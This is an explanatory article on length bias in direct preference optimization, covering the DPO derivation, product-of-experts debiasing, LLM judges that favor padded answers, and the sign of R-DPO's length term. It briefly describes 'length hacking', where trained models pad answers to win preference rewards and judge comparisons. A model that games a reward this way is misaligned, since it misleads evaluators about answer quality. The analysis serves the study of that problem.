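# Length penalties in DPO and related methods, viewed as a fixed bias expert

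## How preference pairs train a model, and where length comes in

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the standard way to train a model on such comparisons. Models trained with DPO tend to write longer answers, which are often no better. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) list "length hacking" among the known failures of preference training. Several variants of DPO try to counter it by adding a length term to the training objective or by dividing by length. The effect of such a term depends on the loss it is added to.

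### From comparisons to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two answers to it, a winner y_w and a loser y_l. A person or another language model chooses the winner. The label records only which answer won, not why it won or how close the choice was.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such labels into something a computer can fit. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

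P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Its input is called the logit, which here is the log-odds that a judge prefers the labeled winner. A logit of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means about 73%, and 2 about 88%. Fitting the model means minimizing −log σ(logit) over all the pairs, which makes the labels people gave as probable as possible.

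RLHF does this in two stages. It first trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers with high reward. During the second stage, a penalty with coefficient β keeps the language model close to a reference model, which is a frozen copy of it from before that stage. The procedure takes a lot of memory and compute. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory at once (the model in training, the reference, the reward model and a value model that helps with the reinforcement learning), and the trainer has to sample new answers at every step.

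DPO gets by with the first two. The penalized problem has a known exact solution, in which the best model's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability times e^(r/β), divided by a normalizing constant Z(x). Solving that for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x),

where π is the trained model and π_ref the reference. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible answer, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share it, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference. What remains contains only the two language models' own probabilities, and the language model can therefore stand in for the reward model:

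logit = β log [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ]

DPO loss = −log σ(logit), averaged over the pairs.

That logit is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers. An answer's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 to give a logit of 1, which means the relative odds of the two answers must change by a factor of about 22,000. A smaller β requires a larger shift to reach the same logit, so it lets the model move further from the reference.

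Each gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's step is weighted by σ(−logit), which is near 1 when the model still orders the pair wrongly and near 0 when it already orders the pair correctly by a wide margin. Adding anything to the logit therefore changes how much the model learns from each pair.

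Another difference is that RLHF applies the penalty for leaving the reference throughout reinforcement learning, whereas in DPO the penalty enters only through the derivation of the loss. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's penalty constrains the model at the optimum but does not actively restrain it on the way there.

### Two ways in for length

Length first comes in through the labels. If the people or models who compare answers lean toward longer ones, the winners will be longer on average, and the loss treats that leaning the same as a judgment of quality. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, argue that this happens with any trait annotators tend to favor. Individual quirks average out over many annotators, but the trained model absorbs the preferences they share. In one test, they ended each answer with a signature and simulated annotators who favored some kinds of first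 name. The model started at even odds and ended up giving the favored kind a probability of 0.96. Because the bias was planted and the annotators were simulated, the test shows the mechanism but gives little evidence of how strong real biases are. But plain DPO also lengthened answers when they trained on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by real annotators.

Some of the preference for longer answers is legitimate. A longer answer often contains more, and a reader who wanted the extra content was right to choose it. The label doesn't record whether the reader chose the answer for its extra content or just for its length.

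The second way in is arithmetic. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The log of a product is a sum, so the log-ratio in the DPO loss is also a sum:

log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = Σ_t log [ π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ],

with one term for each of the answer's |y| tokens. *From r to Q* (2024) develops this view in full and derives DPO with every token as a separate decision.

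Suppose training has made the tokens in each of two answers about 2% more probable on average, an average log-ratio of 0.02 per token. With β = 0.1, an answer of 100 tokens then has an implicit reward of 0.2, and an answer of 200 tokens has 0.4. The difference of 0.2 is the logit of the preference probability, so the longer answer is preferred with a probability of about 55%, even though the average change per token is the same for both.

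*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that this causes long answers, in addition to any bias in the labels. According to the paper, DPO overestimates the reward when the winner is the longer answer and underestimates it when the winner is shorter, so long, plausible winners affect the model more than short, sound ones. The technical report for the language model *Limite 1B* (2026) gives the same reason for replacing the sum with a mean over tokens, and *Thomson* (2026), another recent training report, also uses a length-normalized implicit reward.

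However, at the start of training the two models are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and length makes no difference to the sum. Later, if an answer's tokens have become less probable, a longer answer has a lower implicit reward. This is not a corner case. *Thomson* notes that under DPO the likelihoods of winner and loser can both fall, as long as the loser's falls faster. So the sum seems to amplify the effect of a length difference in whichever direction the token probabilities are already moving, rather than always favor longer answers.

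Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) reach a conclusion similar to Lu's by a different method in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities and find that the slopes are inversely proportional to those probabilities. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so the loss is far steeper with respect to the longer answer's probability. The calculus is right, but it may prove less than it seems to, because training adjusts the model through log-probabilities, and the gradient above gives those of the winner and the loser equal and opposite weight. Length still changes the number of token terms that each answer contributes.

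The two routes are also hard to separate by experiment. Lu and colleagues trained on two subsets of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and observed how the implicit reward differed. The winner was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. But within each subset, length predicts the label perfectly, so a model could learn the pattern from the labels alone.

### A small gap in the data, a large one in the answers

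In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured how much longer, in tokens, preferred answers are than rejected ones in two standard datasets: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and TL;DR, a collection of short summaries of Reddit posts. If the labels alone determined the trained model's answer length, one might expect its answers to lengthen by about the same amount.

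| Dataset | Answer | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | Winner | 79.6 | 57.0 | 74.0 |
| Anthropic dialogue | Loser | 75.7 | 51.0 | 73.3 |
| Reddit summaries | Winner | 37.9 | 36.0 | 13.9 |
| Reddit summaries | Loser | 35.2 | 34.0 | 13.4 |

Preferred answers are longer than rejected ones by an average of 3.9 tokens (about 5%) in the dialogues and 2.7 tokens (about 8%) in the summaries. These differences are small relative to the spread of lengths, roughly a twentieth of a standard deviation for the dialogues and a fifth for the summaries. Yet plain DPO produced answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Park and colleagues attribute this to how the implicit reward behaves on answers unlike any in the training set.

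The main reason to treat length as a problem of the method as well as the data is that a length gap of 5 to 8% led to a doubling in length. Cleaning the labels until winners and losers have equal average length might therefore not be enough.

### Judges that like long answers

A doubling in length has often looked like an improvement in evaluations. Human evaluation is slow, so researchers commonly ask a strong language model to compare a new model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, and they report the new model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. If the judge tends to pick longer answers, a model that has only become wordier scores higher. Park and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, when GPT-4 compared several 13-billion-parameter models with an older OpenAI model, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in the answers.

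Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easy this is to exploit. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions with a GPT-4 judge, and its baseline model scores 50% against itself by construction. They changed only how brief or detailed the prompt asked this model to be. It scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

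Their remedy, the length-controlled win rate, is a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. It models the log-odds of a win as the sum of terms for the model's quality relative to the baseline, the difficulty of the instruction, and the difference in length. The length term levels off, which limits the effect of very large differences. After fitting, they set this term to zero and recompute the win rate, as if both models had written answers of equal length. The range for the same model then shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Over 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this gain is only suggestive (bootstrap p = 0.07).

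The correction can be gamed by cutting bad answers down to a few characters, which can make the regression attribute their losses to shortness. Doing this with GPT-4's answers raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%, or only to 12.2% after Dubois and colleagues added a safeguard. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length still moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer can be worse if it is too short.

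Two studies seem to disagree about whether newer judges still favor longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert human labels, and found a correlation below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave judges pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that a fair verdict was a tie. It scored each judge by the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o was near zero (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter answer (−0.12).

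All five of these judges were also among the 21. The same model can look unbiased on ordinary pairs and strongly biased on padded ones, and padding is closer to what a DPO model produces when its answers get longer without getting better. Norman and colleagues warn against taking their result as proof that the bias is gone. Researchers who compare DPO variants still correct for length. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), for example, uses the length-controlled win rate as its main measure. In its results, the correction raises the win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B from 39.5% to 41.8% and lowers that of a DPO-trained Gemma 2 9B from 70.4% to 66.9%, although the two models' answers have nearly the same average length.

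A length-controlled win rate corrects the score but does not make the model less wordy. Reducing its wordiness requires a length term in training, such as the multiple of the length difference that Park and colleagues add to the DPO logit. The questions are then what the term fixes, what it makes worse, and how much the result depends on the choice of coefficient.

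## Products of experts and bias-only models

Park and colleagues add a length term to the DPO logit. We can treat this term as a second model that predicts the label from only the two answers' lengths. Adding its logit to the first model's makes the pair a product of experts, a way of combining models that Hinton (2002) described in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*. Researchers used the same method to keep text classifiers from relying on shortcuts in their training data, and later to keep reward models from relying on length. Their results give some idea of when it works.

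### Multiplying probabilities

A product of experts multiplies the probabilities that several models give to an outcome, then rescales the result so that all outcomes together have probability 1:

p(d) = f₁(d) · f₂(d) ⋯ fₙ(d) / Σ_c f₁(c) · f₂(c) ⋯ fₙ(c),

where c runs over every possible outcome. The more familiar mixture of models takes an average instead. An average can't be sharper than the models that go into it, but a product can, because each expert can rule out different outcomes. Hinton imagines a product for sentences in which one expert checks that the tenses agree, another that subject and verb agree in number, and a third that adjectives come in the right order. A sentence has to pass all three to get a high probability.

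The sum in the denominator is usually the hard part, and much of Hinton's paper is about training without computing it. A preference label has only two possible outcomes, so here the sum has two terms. Let the main model give the labeled winner a probability of σ(u) and the second expert give it σ(b). They give the loser σ(−u) and σ(−b), since 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z). The product is

σ(u)σ(b) / [ σ(u)σ(b) + σ(−u)σ(−b) ] = σ(u + b).

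We can check this by dividing the numerator and denominator by σ(u)σ(b). Because σ(−z)/σ(z) = e^(−z), the left side becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−u) e^(−b)), which is the sigmoid of u + b. Multiplying the two experts' probabilities therefore multiplies their odds and adds their logits.

With u = 0.4, the main model gives the winner a probability of 59.9%, or odds of 1.49. With b = 1.0, the other expert gives it 73.1%, or odds of 2.72. The product of the odds is 4.06, which corresponds to a probability of 80.2%. When both experts favor the winner, the combined prediction is stronger than either alone. An expert with b = 0 has odds of 1, so it leaves the main model's prediction unchanged.

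The identity holds for any number b, wherever it comes from. Hinton notes that an expert's output need not be a probability as long as it is positive, so a hand-written formula with positive output can also be an expert.

### What is left for the main model

Product-of-experts debiasing trains the main model in a product with a bias-only expert, which takes only the suspect feature as input, and discards that expert after training. Suppose the longer answer wins 80.2% of the time among pairs with a certain length difference. The product fits those labels when its total logit is 1.4. If the bias-only expert supplies 1.0, the main model has to supply only 0.4, so on its own it would pick the longer answer 59.9% of the time. More generally, if s is the log-odds in the labels and the main model is flexible enough, its logit u ends up at s − b, where b is the bias-only expert's logit.

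The sign of the length term is easy to get wrong. Adding a length bonus to the logit during training makes the finished model favor length *less*, because the bonus accounts for part of the length preference in the data that the main model would otherwise have to learn.

The gradient gives the same result. Plain DPO weights each pair by σ(−u), and the extra term changes this weight to σ(−u − b). Ferrara and colleagues point out that a pair therefore affects the model less when the bias already favored the winner, more when the bias favored the loser, and as much as before when the two answers don't differ in the suspect feature. For a pair with u = 0.4, the weight is 0.40 if b = 0, 0.20 if b = 1 and 0.65 if b = −1.

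Suppose 100 pairs have the same length difference, and the longer answer wins 80 of them. Once the main model's logit for the longer answer reaches 0.4, each of those 80 pairs has a weight of about 0.2, and each of the other 20 has a weight of about 0.8. Each group then has a total weight of about 16, and because their updates go in opposite directions, they cancel and the model stops learning about length. Without the expert, the updates would cancel only when the main model's logit reached 1.4.

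### Shortcuts in text classification

In 2019 three groups independently applied this idea to text classifiers. Their main test was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The crowd workers who wrote the standard datasets often made a contradiction by negating the first sentence. A classifier can therefore do well on these datasets by looking for "not", but it then fails on text from elsewhere.

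He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained a small classifier on handcrafted features such as shared words, negation and the difference in length between the two sentences. They froze it, added its scores to those of BERT, a much larger language model, and trained BERT on the sum. They then tested BERT alone on pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, the F1 score for recognizing that the second sentence doesn't follow rose from 7.8 to 70.9. On two other kinds of misleading overlap, it rose from 0.4 to 41.2 and from 11.9 to 61.0. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 84.5% to 81.7%, as one would expect, since the shortcut works there.

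Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) trained both models at once in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. In one test, a model had to judge whether evidence supports a claim, and the bias-only expert read only the claim. BERT's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% on a test set where the wording of the claim gives no clue to the answer, and did not fall on the ordinary test set.

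### When length and content go together

The third group, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), worked out in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* what has to be true for the method to be right. Split an example x into the suspect feature x_b and everything else, x_r. Bayes' rule gives

p(label | x) ∝ p(label | x_r) · p(x_b | label, x_r).

Now assume that x_b and x_r are independent given the label. The last factor then depends on the label alone, and a second use of Bayes' rule turns the expression into

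p(label | x) ∝ p(label | x_r) · p(label | x_b) / p(label).

This is a product of two experts, one of which doesn't use the suspect feature. When preference pairs are in random order, each position wins half the time, so p(label) drops out. We can't train that expert directly, because any answer we give a model has a length. Clark and colleagues instead give the main model the whole input and rely on training to make it act as that expert.

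The assumption is hard to believe for length, because longer answers often contain more. It would mean that among pairs in which the first answer won, knowing that it was also longer tells us nothing about its other merits. If judges care only about content, and more content takes more words, length will still predict the winner, so a length expert trained on their labels will give longer winners a positive b. The labels' log-odds s reflect content alone, so subtracting b leaves the main model with content minus a length penalty that the judges never applied.

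Clark and colleagues designed a test to violate the assumption. They put a token before the second sentence that usually indicated the label, and a marker at the end that showed whether the token was reliable or random. The bias-only expert received only the token, while the main model received the whole input. Where the token was random, an unbiased model would assign a probability of 33% to the class the token indicated. The main model assigned it 22.5%, because it had learned to subtract the expert's contribution when the expert was likely to be wrong, and it kept doing so after the expert was removed. Its accuracy was still 71.9%, well above the 63.2% from ordinary training.

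Their remedy lets the main model scale the expert's logit up or down for each example. In the same test, the 22.5% rose to 34.5% and accuracy rose to 75.8%. But the scale can also shrink to nearly zero, and then the main model learns the bias. An extra penalty prevents this, but its weight needs tuning. Clark and colleagues used weights from 0.005 to 2.0 depending on the task and chose them on the test data, which they acknowledge as a weakness. On a visual question-answering benchmark, the plain product barely helped (39.9% against 39.2%), while the scaled version with the penalty reached 52.1%. A more recent paper, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), also passes the expert's confidence through a weighting function that varies by example.

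### How much the expert picks up

An expert that learns more than the bias causes a different problem. He et al. tested three bias-only experts on SNLI, an inference dataset, with each of three main models. The more accurate the expert was on its own, the worse the main model did on ordinary test data. The table shows this for BERT and for ESIM, an older and weaker network.

| Input to the bias-only expert | Expert alone | ESIM afterwards | BERT afterwards |
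|---|---|---|---|
| No expert (ordinary training) | – | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Second sentence only | 61.8% | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| Handcrafted features | 76.7% | 79.2% | 86.5% |
| All words of both sentences, unordered | 81.2% | 62.3% | 84.7% |

The words of both sentences carry information about meaning. An expert that uses them accounts for part of the task as well as the bias, so the main model doesn't learn that part. If the expert predicted every label perfectly, every gradient would be zero and the main model would learn nothing.

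What an expert learns depends on its inputs and how it is trained. Clark et al. and He et al. train the expert beforehand and freeze it. Karimi Mahabadi et al. train it alongside the main model, but with a separate loss that they block from changing any parameters the two models share. The results are similar on the misleading-overlap test, where BERT reached 67.9% with Clark et al.'s plain product and 66.3% with joint training. In both cases the designer chooses the expert's inputs, so the expert can't learn anything outside them.

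A third possibility is to fix the expert by hand instead of training it. Classification offers a partial precedent for this too. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues moved their models to new datasets, they found that different datasets needed different amounts of debiasing. They multiplied the expert's contribution by a coefficient, also called α, and picked it separately for each dataset from values between 0.4 and 5. The precedent is only partial because the expert itself was still a trained model.

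These methods only change how much the main model's predictions depend on the feature. None of them removes the feature from inside the model, and the title of *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) suggests that it may even become easier to extract.

### A learned length expert in a reward model

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied the method to preference data in *Loose lips sink ships*, using it on the separate reward model in RLHF rather than on DPO. They trained a main reward model with 7 billion parameters and a bias-only expert with 560 million on one joint loss. Both experts received the same answers. To steer the bias-only expert toward length, they relied on its small size, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input, which was meant to blur the text's meaning while leaving its length intact. After training, they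 discarded the small expert and used the main one alone as the reward for reinforcement learning.

The published formula combines the logs of the two experts' scores in a softmax, then passes the difference between two such results through another sigmoid. The idea is the same as in σ(u + b) above, but the two formulas are not exactly equal.

The table gives results on Anthropic's dialogue prompts for three starting models. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The correlations are rank correlations between an answer's reward and its length.

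| Starting model | Correlation, ordinary reward | Correlation, product | Length before RL | Length, ordinary reward | Length, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.24 | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 0.26 | 0.24 | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.14 | 513 | 689 | 586 |

The paper gives no unit for the lengths. They are probably characters, since Shen and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens and several averages exceed that.

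With Alpaca, answers averaged 586 instead of 689, so the method removed a little under 60% of the lengthening that reinforcement learning had caused. The other two models had little lengthening to remove. The correlation between reward and length fell most for BLOOMZ, whose answers hardly changed in length, so a drop in correlation is a poor guide to how much shorter the answers will get. Quality does not seem to have suffered. Human judges preferred the Alpaca model trained with the product to the one trained with the ordinary reward in 57.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 did so in 59.6%.

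Did the small expert really capture length, though? Shen and colleagues varied the size of the models and measured how often each expert predicted the human label:

| Model size | Main expert | Bias-only expert |
|---|---|---|
| 560M | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| 1.7B | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| 3B | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| 7.1B | 67.5% | 66.7% |

It isn't clear whether both experts changed size or only one, but the bias-only expert scored within a point of the main expert every time. Length alone is unlikely to explain this, since the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogues are barely longer than the rejected ones. An expert that had learned only to measure length would also not be expected to improve by ten points across the table.

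Another of their experiments also suggests that the bias-only expert does not mostly reward length. They ran reinforcement learning with this expert as the sole reward. If it mostly rewarded length, the answers should have grown far longer than under the ordinary reward model. Their average length was 684, slightly less than the 689 under the ordinary model. On a second set of prompts, the model trained with the bias-only expert got the highest scores from four of five outside reward models.

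So the small expert learned much of what the main expert learned, despite the noise. By the logic of He and colleagues' experiments, this should have harmed the main expert, yet its accuracy was no lower than that of an ordinary reward model (67.5% against 66.9%). Accuracy may miss the harm, though, because it depends only on which answer scores higher. If each expert took half of the same signal, both would still rank the pairs as before. The answers did get shorter, but it's hard to attribute that to the small expert having isolated length.

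An outside test gives mixed results. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared Shen's method with a fixed penalty that subtracts a multiple of length from the score. It chose the best of 16 mathematical solutions using reward models that score each step.

| Model that wrote the solutions | No correction | Fixed penalty | Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 57.9% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
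| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 48.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| MuggleMath 13B | 44.8% | 44.7% | 43.9% |

Both corrections shortened the chosen solutions in all three cases. The learned expert raised accuracy in one case and lowered it in two, while the fixed penalty barely changed it. The fixed penalty is applied after training instead of during it, but the two approaches are equivalent when the model fits the labels exactly, since both leave s − b. Zheng and colleagues' own method combines a learned bias estimator with a fixed penalty, because a neural network can behave erratically on steps much longer than those it trained on.

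Later work on reward models has also moved away from the plain product of experts. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a separate model to predict the length-related part of the reward, then penalizes correlation between the reward model's output and that prediction.

### What a fixed expert can and cannot do

Unlike Shen's small model, a fixed length expert can't learn anything about content, because its only inputs are two token counts and it has no parameters to train. At 0.01 log-odds per token, a winner that is 100 tokens longer gets b = 1.0. The length term in R-DPO is an expert of this kind.

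But a fixed expert can't fit the data either. A trained expert learns from the data how strongly length predicts the labels, and Ferrara and colleagues keep some of that advantage in DPO by learning the coefficient. A hand-set value may be far off. If the labels favor the longer answer by only 0.3 at a difference of 100 tokens and the expert supplies 1.0, the main model has to learn −0.7 to compensate. Without the expert, it would then pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers only a third of the time, although the labels slightly favored the longer one. If the expert supplies too little, some of the bias stays in the main model.

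Holding the bias expert fixed does not make the independence assumption true. When longer answers win because they contain more, the expert still accounts for part of that preference, so the main model learns to give the extra content less weight than the judges did.

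## The additive length term in regularized DPO

R-DPO uses a fixed length expert, although Park and colleagues did not derive it from products of experts. They subtracted a per-token penalty from the RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation. The penalty appears in the resulting loss with the opposite sign, and at least one survey gives the wrong sign.

### From a penalty to a loss

RLHF looks for the language model π that earns the highest average reward without moving far from the reference model. R-DPO adds a cost of α per token, so the quantity to maximize is the average of

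r(x, y) − α|y| − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

over prompts and over the answers that π itself writes. The average of the last log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are the same.

Taking out a factor of −β and merging the three terms turns the objective into −β times the average of

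log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · e^((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) ) ].

The expression below π(y|x) is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1 over all answers. If we call its sum Z(x) and divide by it, we get one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x).

For each prompt, the objective is now β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Since Z(x) doesn't depend on π, the objective is maximized when the divergence is zero, which means π = π*.

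Even a small penalty per token can have a large effect, because the formula divides it by β. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, each extra token multiplies an answer's relative odds by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. Fifty extra tokens reduce those odds by a factor of about 148, and it takes 0.5 in additional reward to offset the reduction.

The next step is to solve for the reward, which moves the length cost to the other side of the equation:

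r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + α|y| + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the winner's reward and the loser's. Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels, as it does in plain DPO. The two lengths usually differ, so the length terms stay. Replacing π* with the model in training gives

logit = β log [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)

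R-DPO loss = −log σ(logit), averaged over the pairs.

The loss for one pair is −log σ(u + αΔ), where u stands for the first two terms, which are the logit of plain DPO, and Δ is the length difference |y_w| − |y_l|. Park and colleagues point out that the derivation also works for other penalties, since no step depends on what |y| measures. A designer could penalize bullet points or exclamation marks in the same way.

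### Why the term has a plus sign

R-DPO lowers the loss when the winner is longer, because αΔ is then positive and raises the logit. This is the opposite of what someone who wants shorter answers might expect.

As with any bias-only expert, the model does not have to learn what the length term supplies. Suppose the labels imply log-odds of 0.8 for a winner that is 50 tokens longer. Plain DPO has to bring u up to 0.8. With α = 0.01, the length term supplies 0.5 and u only has to reach 0.3, so training pushes the model less toward making the longer answer more probable. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which uses the same length term, explains the term's sign similarly, saying that after convergence the preference and length parts together represent the same underlying reward, whatever the coefficients.

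The term also has no gradient of its own, because the two answers come from a fixed dataset and training can't change their lengths. The credit for a long winner therefore can't teach the model to write long answers. It only changes the size of the pair's gradient with respect to u.

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists R-DPO in a table with a minus sign before the length term. With a positive α, that version would require u to reach 1.3 in the example above, and the trained model would favor long responses more than one trained with plain DPO. Anyone who implements the loss from that table has to make α negative to get R-DPO.

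The mistake may come from methods that look similar. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes two other variants of DPO, ODPO and SimPO, in the common form −log σ(r_w − r_l − γ₀), where r_w and r_l are the rewards of winner and loser and γ₀ is a target margin. With a positive margin, the winner's reward must exceed the loser's by γ₀ before the logit reaches zero. In this form, R-DPO has a margin of −αΔ, which lowers the required reward gap when the winner is longer and raises it when the winner is shorter.

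### The length expert on a single pair

By the identity for adding logits, σ(u + αΔ) is exactly the product of two experts, one that gives the winner probability σ(u) and one that gives it probability σ(αΔ). This holds for every pair at every step of training.

After training there is no bias-only network to discard, because the length expert exists only as a number in the loss.

The length term still affects the finished model. The formula for π* is also a product of factors, but it gives a distribution over answers instead of labels, and its length factor is e^(−α|y|/β). R-DPO's ideal model is therefore plain DPO's ideal model with every answer's probability multiplied by that factor and rescaled. Because the length expert favors long answers during training, the model learns a matching preference for short ones.

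The table shows the gradient weight, σ(−u − αΔ), for a pair whose lengths differ by 50 tokens. At the start of training, u is 0. The last column gives the weight once the model itself favors the winner with u = 1.

| α | Winner is | αΔ | Length expert's probability for the winner | Weight at u = 0 | Weight at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | longer or shorter | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
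| 0.01 | 50 tokens longer | +0.5 | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 50 tokens shorter | −0.5 | 37.8% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 50 tokens longer | +2.5 | 92.4% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 50 tokens shorter | −2.5 | 7.6% | 0.92 | 0.82 |

At α = 0.01, a pair with the shorter winner starts with 1.6 times the weight of a pair with the longer winner. At α = 0.05, the ratio is 12.

Park and colleagues describe the term as a learning rate for each example that changes in proportion to the length difference. This is a good approximation when αΔ is small. At u = 0, the weight is then about 0.5 − αΔ/4. For the longer winner at α = 0.01, this gives 0.375, close to the exact value of 0.378. At α = 0.05, it gives −0.125, which is impossible because the weight always lies between 0 and 1.

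The weight is never negative, so the length term can't reverse a label, however long the winner is. But a large α can nearly delete pairs with much longer winners from the dataset. At α = 0.05, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer than its loser starts with a weight of 0.007.

Most of the length term's effect comes from the spread of the lengths, because the average gap between winners and losers is small. In Park and colleagues' dialogue data, winners are 3.9 tokens longer on average, so at α = 0.01 the average term is about 0.04. But the lengths have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, and a difference of that size gives a term of 0.74, positive or negative. Even if winners and losers had the same average length, the term would still change the weights of individual pairs.

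### A price on length or a correction for bias

In the derivation above, the reward r represents whatever drives the annotators' labels, including any preference for length, and the person who trains the model subtracts a penalty of α per token. The penalty might reflect reading time, the cost of generating text, or a wish for brevity. It isn't an estimate of what annotators prefer, so their labels can't show it to be wrong.

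Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) take this view explicitly in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*. They leave any length bias from the labels in the estimated reward and apply the penalty only when optimizing the language model. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* also treats length as a second objective to trade off against preference.

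The same loss follows from a different assumption. Suppose that annotators judge an answer's quality q correctly but give it a bonus of θ for every token, so that

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( q(x, y_w) − q(x, y_l) + θΔ ).

Suppose also that we want the best model for q without the bonus. By the ordinary DPO derivation, the difference in q equals u, so the logit is u + θΔ. This is R-DPO with α = θ. Ferrara and colleagues derive their method similarly, but they learn θ and let the user declare any attribute. On this reading, α estimates how far the annotators overvalue length, in log-odds per token, so it has a correct value even if nobody knows it.

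Park and colleagues derive their loss as a penalty on length, but they discuss their results as a separation of quality from length, which better fits reading α as a correction for length bias. The choice of reading does not affect training, since the same loss on the same data produces the same model, but it does affect how to judge the result. If a trained model favors the shorter of two equally good answers, this is the intended effect of a penalty, but it means a correction was too large. Ferrara and colleagues describe such an outcome under R-DPO as an inversion of the bias. If the annotators have no length bias, the correct α is zero on the bias reading, but a designer could still choose any penalty.

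The two readings also call for different evidence. If the term is meant to trade quality for brevity, it should shorten answers as much as possible for a given loss of quality, so the natural test is to plot quality against length for several values of α. Work on length penalties in reinforcement learning often takes this form. *DLER* (2025) compares four penalties under one training recipe and finds that changing the penalty moves the model along the trade-off between accuracy and length without improving that trade-off. If the term is meant to correct a bias, the test is whether the trained model still favors longer answers when length does not indicate quality.

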